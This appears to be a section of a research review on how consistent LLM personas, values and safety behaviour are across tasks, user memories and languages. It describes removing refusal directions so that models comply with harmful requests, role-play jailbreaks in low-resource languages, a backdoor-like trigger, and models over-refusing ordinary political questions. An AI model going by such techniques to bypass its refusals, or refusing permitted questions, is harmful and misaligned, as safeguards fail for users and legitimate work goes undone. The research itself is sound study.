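A questionnaire and a game are different prompts, and may put the network in different states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding the same steering vector to the activations in both. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two games, one in which the model turns over cards and one in which it pumps up a balloon that may burst. They also gave the models two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and one that asked directly about risky activities.

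The researchers used nine methods to build vectors for risk-taking and tested the vectors in 20 conditions, which varied the assigned persona, the layers they steered and details of how they built the vector. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average effect of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed this threshold.

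| Source of the vector | Changed self-report | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or Big Five traits | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

One of the methods based on descriptions follows the persona-vector recipe of Chen and colleagues. The resulting vector made a model describe itself as bold but didn't reliably make it play boldly. If this holds more widely, a projection onto a persona vector may show how an agent talks about itself but reveal little about the risks it takes.

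The vectors derived from the model's own choices don't capture general boldness either, since they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. Vectors derived from instructions seemed to link self-report and behaviour, but they relied heavily on surface cues such as choosing larger numbers. When the researchers removed those cues, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

Combining two vectors could also push self-report and behaviour in opposite directions. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations made the model report one attitude to risk and act on the opposite one.

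The split is unlikely to be random noise, because random vectors supplied the baseline, and it does not depend on one questionnaire or one game. The trait vectors had no reliable effect in the games at any strength the researchers tried, although other vectors had large effects there. Some adaptation to the task is possible, since a bold character might sensibly play a simple game of chance by its odds. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that talking like a risk-taker and acting like one are separate in these four models.

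The evidence that larger models connect traits and behaviour better is mixed. In the study by Han and colleagues, only the largest Qwen model had links between the two that matched the human direction clearly more often than chance, at 82%. But the same model had the largest fall in the 2026 study, from +0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 on the harder test of separate conversations.

### Values in short and long answers

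A model may also seem to hold different values when it can give a longer answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after post-training. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two actions and a list of values supporting each action. In the short format, the model chose an action. A rating system designed for team games then estimated the strength of 301 values, treating the values that supported the chosen action as the winning team.

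In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with instructions to start with those that reflected its most preferred values. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier got higher scores. For example, if honesty first appears in argument 2 of 10 in one answer and in argument 4 of 10 in another, its average position is 0.3 and its score is −0.3.

Scores from short and long answers correlated only weakly at every length, and post-training modestly improved the match. Nair and Wang also measured noise by sampling ten long answers per dilemma and comparing the resulting value rankings. OLMo-7B's rankings agreed poorly with one another, so noise may account for some of its mismatch between formats.

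The two formats also measure different things, since a choice shows which set of values the model favors overall, while the order of arguments shows which value it mentions first. A person could choose to tell a friend the truth out of honesty and still mention kindness first when explaining the choice. This difference may therefore explain part of the weak correlation, even if the model's values are the same in both formats.

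Comparing long answers of different lengths is fairer because the scoring stays the same. The results for 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with the results for 5. However, each value is scored only from the answers that mention it, and shorter answers mention fewer values. Agreement was generally lower on survey questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on everyday dilemmas. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is more useful as a warning about short tests than as a measure of today's Assistants.

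### Comparing behaviour with behaviour

Researchers can largely avoid self-description by observing how a model acts in several tasks. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, built a temperament profile this way for ten models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It has four scales:

- reactivity, or how much answers change with irrelevant changes in phrasing or setting
- compliance with instructions and pressure
- sociality, or unprompted attention to the relationship with the user
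- resilience, or how well performance holds up under stress.

A model's compliance on one task may not predict its compliance on another. Qwen3 8B scored 0.947 for following formatting instructions and never gave up an opinion in five rounds of pressure from a user. Gemma 2 9B scored nearly as well on formatting, at 0.901, but gave up its opinion every time. Across the nine post-trained models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.002.

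Jeong calls the two measures fully independent, but nine models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from about −0.66 to 0.67. The comparison of warmth towards users with cooperation in a game against other models, which Jeong presents as exploratory, provides even weaker evidence. Its correlation of −0.117 comes from four models, and the confidence interval covers nearly every possible value.

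Qwen3 and two other post-trained models held on to their opinions best, but Qwen3 was also the most easily misled of the nine by false premises in a question. Gemma 2 gave up every opinion yet mostly resisted false premises. This doesn't necessarily mean that either model has an inconsistent character. A sensible assistant follows a request for bullet points but declines to change a considered view just because someone insists, so we shouldn't expect a single trait of compliance to cover both.

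The models always generated their most probable words, so noise on retest should be small. Format sensitivity is harder to rule out, because scripts scored most answers by counting keywords and applying fixed rules. A model that yielded politely but in unusual words could get the wrong score. The reactivity scale does at least measure sensitivity to format, and scores on it ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 among the post-trained models.

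### When the Assistant remembers the user

Many chat products now store facts about a user and add them to later prompts, so the Assistant may have different information about two people who ask the same question. Often it should adapt its answer, for example by suggesting a cheaper holiday to a student. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored facts also affect answers to questions where they should not matter.

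The researchers collected 422 open-ended questions on topics such as careers, relationships and money, after a language model and three people had filtered out questions whose answers depend on who is asking. They then placed a sentence about the user before each question. These sentences covered ten kinds of attribute, including age, occupation and disability. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

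A language model labelled each step of the written reasoning with the kind of value it expressed, such as preventing harm or personal feeling. The main score is the number of mismatches after aligning the sequence of labels with the sequence from an answer given without stored information, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the reasoning goes from protective to practical to social without stored information, and from personal to practical to social with it, one of three steps differs and the score is 0.33.

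Two answers to the same question can differ even when nothing is added to the prompt, so Fang and colleagues compared the effect of an attribute with this normal variation. The table gives the result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means relative to the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{attribute}} - \mu_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean difference score, either with the attribute or with nothing added, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. For example, if the mean is 0.25 for repeats with nothing added and 0.34 when the user's age is mentioned, and the standard deviation is 0.10, then $d = 0.9$. The range for Qwen3-4B comes from a second score, which also compares how often each kind of value appears.

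| | Range of Cohen's *d* across attributes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75–0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77–0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37–0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35–0.49 |

An effect of 0.35 means that if we pair a random answer given with the attribute added and a random repeat with nothing added, the answer with the attribute differs more from the original 60% of the time. For an effect of 0.98, the figure is 76%, and with no effect it would be 50%. These percentages assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The effects are clear on average but wouldn't show in every answer. Being transgender and having a disability were usually among the three attributes with the largest effects.

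The controls account well for noise and trivial changes in format. Adding meaningless text to the prompt didn't significantly increase the difference score, while mentioning a major event such as a bereavement raised it by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all four models, the attributes had clearly larger effects than meaningless text. However, the experiment lacks a control that adds a meaningful sentence unrelated to the user, such as a remark about the weather. It therefore can't separate the effect of the user's identity from the effect of any sentence that gives the model something to discuss.

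It is also debatable how much of the change is appropriate. Someone who mentions a disability before asking about a dispute at work may want the Assistant to consider it, even if the best advice is the same. The sentence came directly before the question, so a model could reasonably take it as part of the request. But people rated the answers as less helpful and more distracted, which suggests that at least some of the adaptation was unwanted.

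The study measures written reasoning, so it shows that the Assistant justifies its recommendations differently for transgender users, but not that the recommendations themselves differ. The final answers often remained plausible. Further training reduced the effect without removing it. In Qwen3-4B, the best method lowered the average difference score from 0.242 to 0.204.

### How far the comparison with people goes

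Kind's comparison with people, who talk differently in different company, also applies to traits. A person can be bold on a ski slope and careful with money. Psychologists have argued about how consistent traits are across situations since at least the 1960s, and weak correlations between broad traits and single acts are part of the evidence. It would be unfair to call the Assistant incoherent because its Big Five scores don't predict how it plays one card game.

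Weak links between single acts can also hide a strong general tendency. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.1, the averages over two separate sets of 20 situations correlate at

$$\frac{20 \times 0.1}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

Most studies on models use only one or two tasks per trait, so they could easily miss such a tendency. They are much better evidence that questionnaires don't predict single acts than that models lack broad traits.

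However, the human correlation of 0.20 mostly describes differences between people, such as whether more cautious people gamble less, while the correlations in the study of 11 models describe variation within each model under different settings. The same value would mean different things in the two cases, so the reported match with human levels is less impressive than it sounds. Comparing many models with each other would be closer to the human research, but MTI had only nine post-trained models for this.

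Human variation also doesn't excuse inconsistency in a model when nothing relevant about the situation has changed. Someone may sensibly take more risks in one game than in another, but we would doubt answers that changed because the rating scale ran from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. People are sensitive to wording and order too, so models should be compared with people rather than with perfect consistency. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play various characters, ranked the characters on personal values after conversations about different topics, and compared the rankings. Every model was less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models. The gap may be smaller for today's default Assistant, because the study tested older models playing assigned characters.

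The work on stored user information includes the newest model tested in any of these studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison with people is least reassuring in this work. People also reason differently about the same problem when they learn that someone is disabled, and they can do so out of tact or prejudice. Both can be part of a stable character that responds to a particular cue, like the model that turned evil only when the year was 1984.

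## The same model in different languages

The language of a question is also a cue about the user. Someone who asks for a lunch recipe in Swahili probably has different ingredients from someone who asks in Swedish, so a good assistant won't always give both the same answer. There is less reason for its honesty, caution or political judgement to change. Researchers have taken most measurements so far in English, including those that define the Assistant Axis, so most of the work can't show whether these traits change with the language.

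### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built the axis separately in English and 30 other languages. They used Qwen3-32B, which supports more than 100 languages and is one of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied. They drew 30 roles and 50 questions at random from the original lists and had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translate them. They then repeated the original procedure in each language. The shorter lists made little difference in English, where the resulting axis has a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

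The similarity between Qwen's English axis and its 30 axes for other languages ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. All 30 values would be 1 if Qwen had the same Assistant in every language and the method measured it perfectly.

These figures mean little without repeat runs, because each axis comes from a limited number of answers and even two axes from the same language will differ. Yoo and colleagues extracted the English axis twice, and the two versions had a similarity of 0.969. Two extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so the Swahili axis is noisier.

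In a space with thousands of dimensions, the random errors of two runs are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the axis itself. The measured similarity between two languages is then roughly

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the similarities between repeat runs in each language. For English and Swahili, the square root is 0.927. Two identical axes would therefore still show a similarity of about 0.93, and the measured 0.378 corresponds to a true value of about 0.41. Random error explains very little of the difference. Spanish is another matter. If its axis is as noisy as the English one, the true similarity is about 0.94, so the two axes may be nearly the same.

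Repeat runs reveal only errors that vary between runs. A misleading Swahili translation of "provocateur" would affect both runs, so repeating the run would not reveal it.

### Resources, tokens and the Chinese exception

The axes differ most from the English axis in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues estimated how much text each language has online from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The last row of the table uses a persona vector for the Assistant character, which they built using Chen and colleagues' method.

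| | Over 1% of pages | 0.1% to 1% | Under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages other than English | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Mean similarity to the English axis | 0.846 | 0.777 | 0.577 |
| Responses judged as full role-play | 82.4% | 68.4% | 37.9% |
| Mean similarity to the English persona vector | 0.918 | 0.860 | 0.713 |

A language's share of pages correlates at 0.774 with how similar its axis is to the English axis, and at 0.904 with the length of its axis. The length is the distance between the default Assistant and the average role, so a short axis means that the model's default answers and its role-play have similar activations.

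The axis could be shorter in these languages because the Assistant is less distinct in them, or because the model is worse at playing other characters in them. If the model plays a shaman weakly in Burmese, for example, the axis gets shorter even if the default Assistant is the same as in English. Yoo and colleagues recalculated the axes from all responses, including those the judge hadn't counted as full role-play, and the correlations barely changed. This shows that the judge's selection doesn't cause the pattern, but it can't rule out weak role-play, because the full set of responses contains even more of it.

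Another possible cause is that models split words from rarer languages into more and shorter tokens, and an average over these may carry less meaning. The number of tokens per character correlates with similarity to the English axis at −0.875, more strongly than the share of pages does. When Yoo and colleagues put the two measures into one regression, both still predicted the similarity, but only the share of pages still predicted the length. How close a language's vocabulary is to English no longer mattered once the regression included the share of pages.

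The pattern also appears in two other models, though less strongly in Llama. The table gives the correlations with a language's share of pages. "Default position" is how far the default Assistant's activation lies along the English axis.

| | Similarity to English axis | Length of axis | Default position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
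| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

Chinese doesn't fit the pattern in Qwen. It has one of the largest shares of web pages, yet its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 with English. Its average similarity with the 29 other languages is 0.509, while those 29 average 0.785 with one another. The Chinese axis is also the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Assistant persona has an additional element in Chinese, which may be rule-following. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and other researchers found that Qwen3 models refuse to answer or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. An Assistant defined partly by following rules might be further from other characters than one defined by helpfulness alone. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words the Chinese axis makes the model more likely to say. These included "adherence"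 but also several sexual terms, so they are weak support for this explanation. If it is right, Chinese should differ less from other languages in Gemma and Llama, whose developers are American.

The other 29 languages average about 0.75 with English and are also slightly closer to one another than to English. Their prompts were translated from the English originals, which may account for some of the difference.

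The same analysis of words also suggests that the axes share content across languages. The word most closely associated with the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. These words are English even for the Tamil and Thai axes. Chinese was again the exception. The Assistant end of the axis therefore seems to represent offering or prescribing something in nearly every language, although the axis's exact direction varies.

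### A cap calibrated in English

Activation capping keeps the projection on the Assistant Axis from falling below a floor, which Lu and colleagues chose using activations recorded in English. Yoo and colleagues compared this floor with the average default activation in each language, at the layers where capping works best in Qwen. Only the English default lies above the floor, so the cap would alter the model's ordinary answers in the other 30 languages even when nobody had asked it to play a role. It would shift activations most in the lowest-resource languages.

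This follows largely from the differences in direction and length. Let $m_L$ be the average role activation in language $L$, $a_L$ its axis, $\theta_L$ the angle between that axis and the English one, and $\hat{a}_{\text{en}}$ the English axis at unit length. The projection of the default activation $d_L$ is

$$d_L \cdot \hat{a}_{\text{en}} = m_L \cdot \hat{a}_{\text{en}} + \lVert a_L \rVert \cos\theta_L$$

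For English, the second term is 23.17, the full length of the axis. For Chinese, it is 28.25 × 0.621 = 17.5, because the long axis partly makes up for the difference in direction. A language with an axis of length 12 (an invented figure) and Swahili's similarity of 0.378 would get only 4.5. Its default would have a low projection unless its roles also sat much higher on the English axis. The three correlations with resources are therefore closely related rather than independent findings.

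A low projection in Swahili can mean that the Assistant is closer to role-play there, or that the English axis doesn't measure the persona well in Swahili. Results from Yoo and colleagues support the first reading. Harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak were closer to the default in low-resource languages (0.057 of the typical size of an activation) than in high-resource languages (0.080). But the comparison included only two high-resource and three low-resource languages, and their confidence intervals overlap.

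A developer could calibrate the floor separately for each language. Also replacing the English axis with the language's own might matter less, since the rates of harmful answers under steering differed by only about two percentage points between the two axes.

### Refusal and trait directions

Other directions appear to vary less. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, extracted refusal directions in 14 languages from translated sets of harmful and harmless requests. These directions were approximately parallel. Removing the English direction from the activations stopped models from refusing in the other languages almost as effectively as in English. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked across languages.

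However, the models were not equally safe in every language, even though their refusal directions were parallel. Wang and colleagues found that activations for harmful and harmless requests were often poorly separated outside English. A model can therefore have the same refusal direction in two languages and still fail to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in one of them.

Only one of the 14 languages, Yoruba, has very few resources. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The separation score in the table would be 1 if harmful and harmless requests formed two tight groups far apart, and is near 0 if the groups overlap.

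| | Complies with harmful requests | Complies after adding the English refusal direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. Adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir and Tajik by about half, even though those languages' own directions are quite different from it.

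Directions from languages where the model rarely refuses worked less well. Ivanova concludes that they are too weak or noisy to change refusals reliably in any language, but her results are mixed. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from about 25% to 72%. In Bashkir and Tajik themselves, removing either direction had almost no effect or lowered compliance.

Much of this is probably due to the method. If the model answers nearly all the harmful requests, comparing them with harmless ones reveals little about refusal. The Assistant Axis has a similar weakness in languages where the model rarely plays a role fully.

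Trait vectors also transfer between languages, but unevenly. Yoo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Kang in which persona vectors for evil transferred better from high-resource languages to low-resource ones than the other way round. Refusal shows a similar asymmetry, and in both cases the reason may be that vectors from high-resource languages are less noisy measurements.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, transferred traits through the model's parameters instead of its activations. They trained a model on dialogues that show a trait such as high extraversion, subtracted the original parameters from the trained ones, and added the difference to a Korean version of the same model. This shifted the Korean model's scores on a Korean questionnaire in the intended direction. The model evidently doesn't need to learn extraversion from scratch in each language, although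 the shift in questionnaire scores may not extend to other behaviour.

### Swiss votes in four languages

For every national vote, Switzerland publishes an official booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) used these booklets to compare models' political judgement across languages without translating anything. He gave nine leading models the text for 48 votes held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a plain yes or no. The main comparison uses only the short summary of each proposal and leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 98% of the German questions.

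A model counts as consistent on a vote if all its usable answers agree. The last column, calculated from the yes rates, is the consistency we would expect if a model's answers in the four languages were unrelated.

| | Consistent | Yes: German | Yes: French | Yes: Italian | Yes: Romansh | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 13% |
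| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 14% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 20% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 9% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of 48 votes, Claude on three, and Mistral on half. Qwen and Grok have the same score, but Grok's is much less impressive because it rejected nearly everything in every language, and a model that always votes no gets a perfect consistency score.

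Some of this variation may have little to do with language. When Barmettler changed how much information the models received, their answers were 81% to 96% consistent, so scores of around 80% across languages are not clearly lower than those a longer text can produce. The scores of Mistral and Llama are clearly lower, and these were the only two models with statistically significant differences between languages.

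Llama's differences all involve Italian, in which it approved 94% of the proposals. Italian has plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation. The models' answers also didn't seem to follow Swiss voting patterns. The differences between their German and French answers weren't significantly related to those between German- and French-speaking cantons, though 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest relation.

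The consistency scores leave out refusals, which also depend on the language. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its yes rate of 82% comes from about 28 answers. If the refusals counted as no, the rate would be about 48%. Leaving them out also makes agreement by chance more likely, since four answers chosen by coin toss all match 12.5% of the time, while three answers all match 25% of the time. Gemini refused 98% of the short questions in German but only 54% in Romansh.

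The format of the question mattered as well as its language. Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss election candidates fill in, but only in German. The models' answers agreed most with left-wing parties. On the votes, the eight remaining models were generally closer to the official recommendations of centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the votes. Part of the drop in agreement with the left may come from the change from four answer options to two, but that alone shouldn't make agreement highest with centrist parties. A very consistent model such as GPT-5.4 may therefore vote the same way across languages and still not have a political position that is stable across formats.

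### Consistent answers and correct answers

When GPT-5.4 answered in German, it matched the actual outcome of 97.9% of the votes, the same figure as its consistency score. The two measures can differ, however. Grok gave the same answer in all languages on 83.3% of votes but matched the outcome on only 60.4%.

Memorization could raise both figures. The models' training data probably included news reports about many of the results, and a model that has memorized that a proposal failed can answer no in all four languages. Barmettler points out that memorization can't explain why Mistral and Llama are inconsistent. It could explain some of the consistency of GPT-5.4 and Claude, which might be less consistent on proposals nobody has voted on yet. For six models, agreement with the outcome was not significantly lower on votes held after the model's release, but few such votes were available.

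*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) explains that a model can also be equally accurate in two languages and still inconsistent. Suppose a model is asked the same yes-or-no questions in English and Persian and gets 60% right in each language, but never misses the same question in both. Its answers differ on the 40% it gets wrong in English and the 40% it gets wrong in Persian, so they agree on only the remaining 20%. Conversely, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is fully consistent.

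A model's accuracy in different languages doesn't show how consistent it is across them. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 17 models judge whether answers to questions on public issues expressed appropriate values, in 14 languages. Accuracy varied considerably between languages. But the questions came from online platforms such as Reddit and Zhihu, so they were not the same in every language, and some languages may have had harder ones. A model that applied the same standards in every language could still have produced these gaps.

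Resck and colleagues measured consistency directly, with multiple-choice questions about everyday culture in eight languages. Their score corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They count each invalid answer as a disagreement instead of dropping it, which avoids the problem with Mistral's refusals. In the Swiss data, a correction of the same form gives 0.81 for Qwen and 0.57 for Grok.

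| | All eight languages | Higher-resource | Lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.469 | 0.392 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.461 | 0.271 |

Agreement was lower among languages with fewer resources in all three models. Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A model asked for a famous writer might name Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish because it guesses where the user lives. Adding a prompt that specified the nationality should remove the need to guess, but it raised the overall scores by only 0.015 to 0.037 on average. The language of the prompt apparently still influenced the answers when the nationality was specified.

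Training improved consistency more. Resck and colleagues trained the models to prefer whichever answer was most common across languages, which raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.10. The method doesn't need correct answers, so it would reinforce the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test in 14 languages to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, including the Qwen model from the 31-language work. The test has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10. They varied the instructions, the order of the options and several other details, using 300 combinations for each version of a model. Changing the language often shifted the result by about 0.5 to 0.8 points.

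Debevc and colleagues interpret these shifts as drift in the measurement, not as different political views. Their main reason is that assigned political characters stayed in roughly the same arrangement in every language, with a left-libertarian character always closer to the left-libertarian region than to the authoritarian right. This shows that the models can tell political positions apart in all 14 languages. But the default Assistant could still hold slightly different opinions in some languages, and a shift of half a point is too small to decide between the two explanations.

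### Translators and judges

Poor translation could by itself produce many of the differences between axes. Yoo and colleagues did not have native speakers check the prompts. If GPT-5.6 Sol translates less accurately into languages with less text online, the Swahili prompts will contain vaguer roles and questions than the Spanish ones, and the axes will differ in the way Yoo and colleagues report. Researchers could test this by translating the Swahili prompts back into English and extracting an axis with them. If that axis closely matched the original English one, the translations would have preserved the content that determines the axis.

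Ivanova, who is fluent in Russian and has some background in Turkish and Persian, reviewed her translations by hand. She still found the weakest shared structure in Bashkir and Tajik. Barmettler's official texts are better than these translations, although the title of each vote stayed in German in every condition. Mistral was also inconsistent across languages when given the official texts, so bad translation can't fully explain the differences in behaviour.

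Using a language model as a judge raises a similar problem. A judge that reads Javanese less well than Italian may miss that a character has claimed to be an AI, or mistake a garbled answer for a harmful one. This matters less for the direction and length of the axis, because those results held without the judge's selection. Harmfulness scores have no such check. The Swiss votes and the Political Compass avoid the problem, since a program can read a yes or no, or the probability of each option. But they cover only opinions, not warmth, flattery or how the Assistant treats someone in distress.

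### Whether different geometry means a different character

A similarity of 0.378 does not show that Swahili speakers talk to a different Assistant, because two directions can be nearly perpendicular and still carry the same information. Suppose two activations are always equal, and both track how helpful an answer is. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero, yet each answer has the same score along both.

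*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found something similar with personas. It trained a probe, a direction that predicts how much a model likes a task, for each of seven personas. The probes had low cosine similarities with one another, and the slacker persona's probe was nearly perpendicular to all the others. Even so, a probe trained on one persona could predict the preferences of another. This result applies less directly to the Assistant Axis, which is a difference of averages, because training a probe can produce quite different directions that predict equally well. It is still a reason not to treat cosine similarity as a measure of how alike two characters are.

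A model can behave differently in two languages even when its internal geometry is similar in both. Belarusian and English have nearly parallel refusal directions, but the model complies with five times as many harmful requests in Belarusian as in English.

In Qwen3-32B, the axis moves steadily away from English as a language's resources decrease. Debevc and colleagues found no such simple pattern in political answers from a set of models that included Qwen3-32B. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted the answers about as much as French and German did. If the axis captured everything about the Assistant's character, including its opinions, languages with fewer resources should also shift the political answers more.

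Yoo and colleagues' results show that a tool calibrated in English can give wrong readings for the same model in other languages. To test whether the differences in geometry reflect differences in character, researchers would have to get native speakers to score Qwen's honesty, flattery and caution in many languages, then check whether the languages with the most distant axes also differ most in behaviour. They would need to compare languages with similar resources, because a model that is poor at Burmese will behave differently in Burmese whatever its character.
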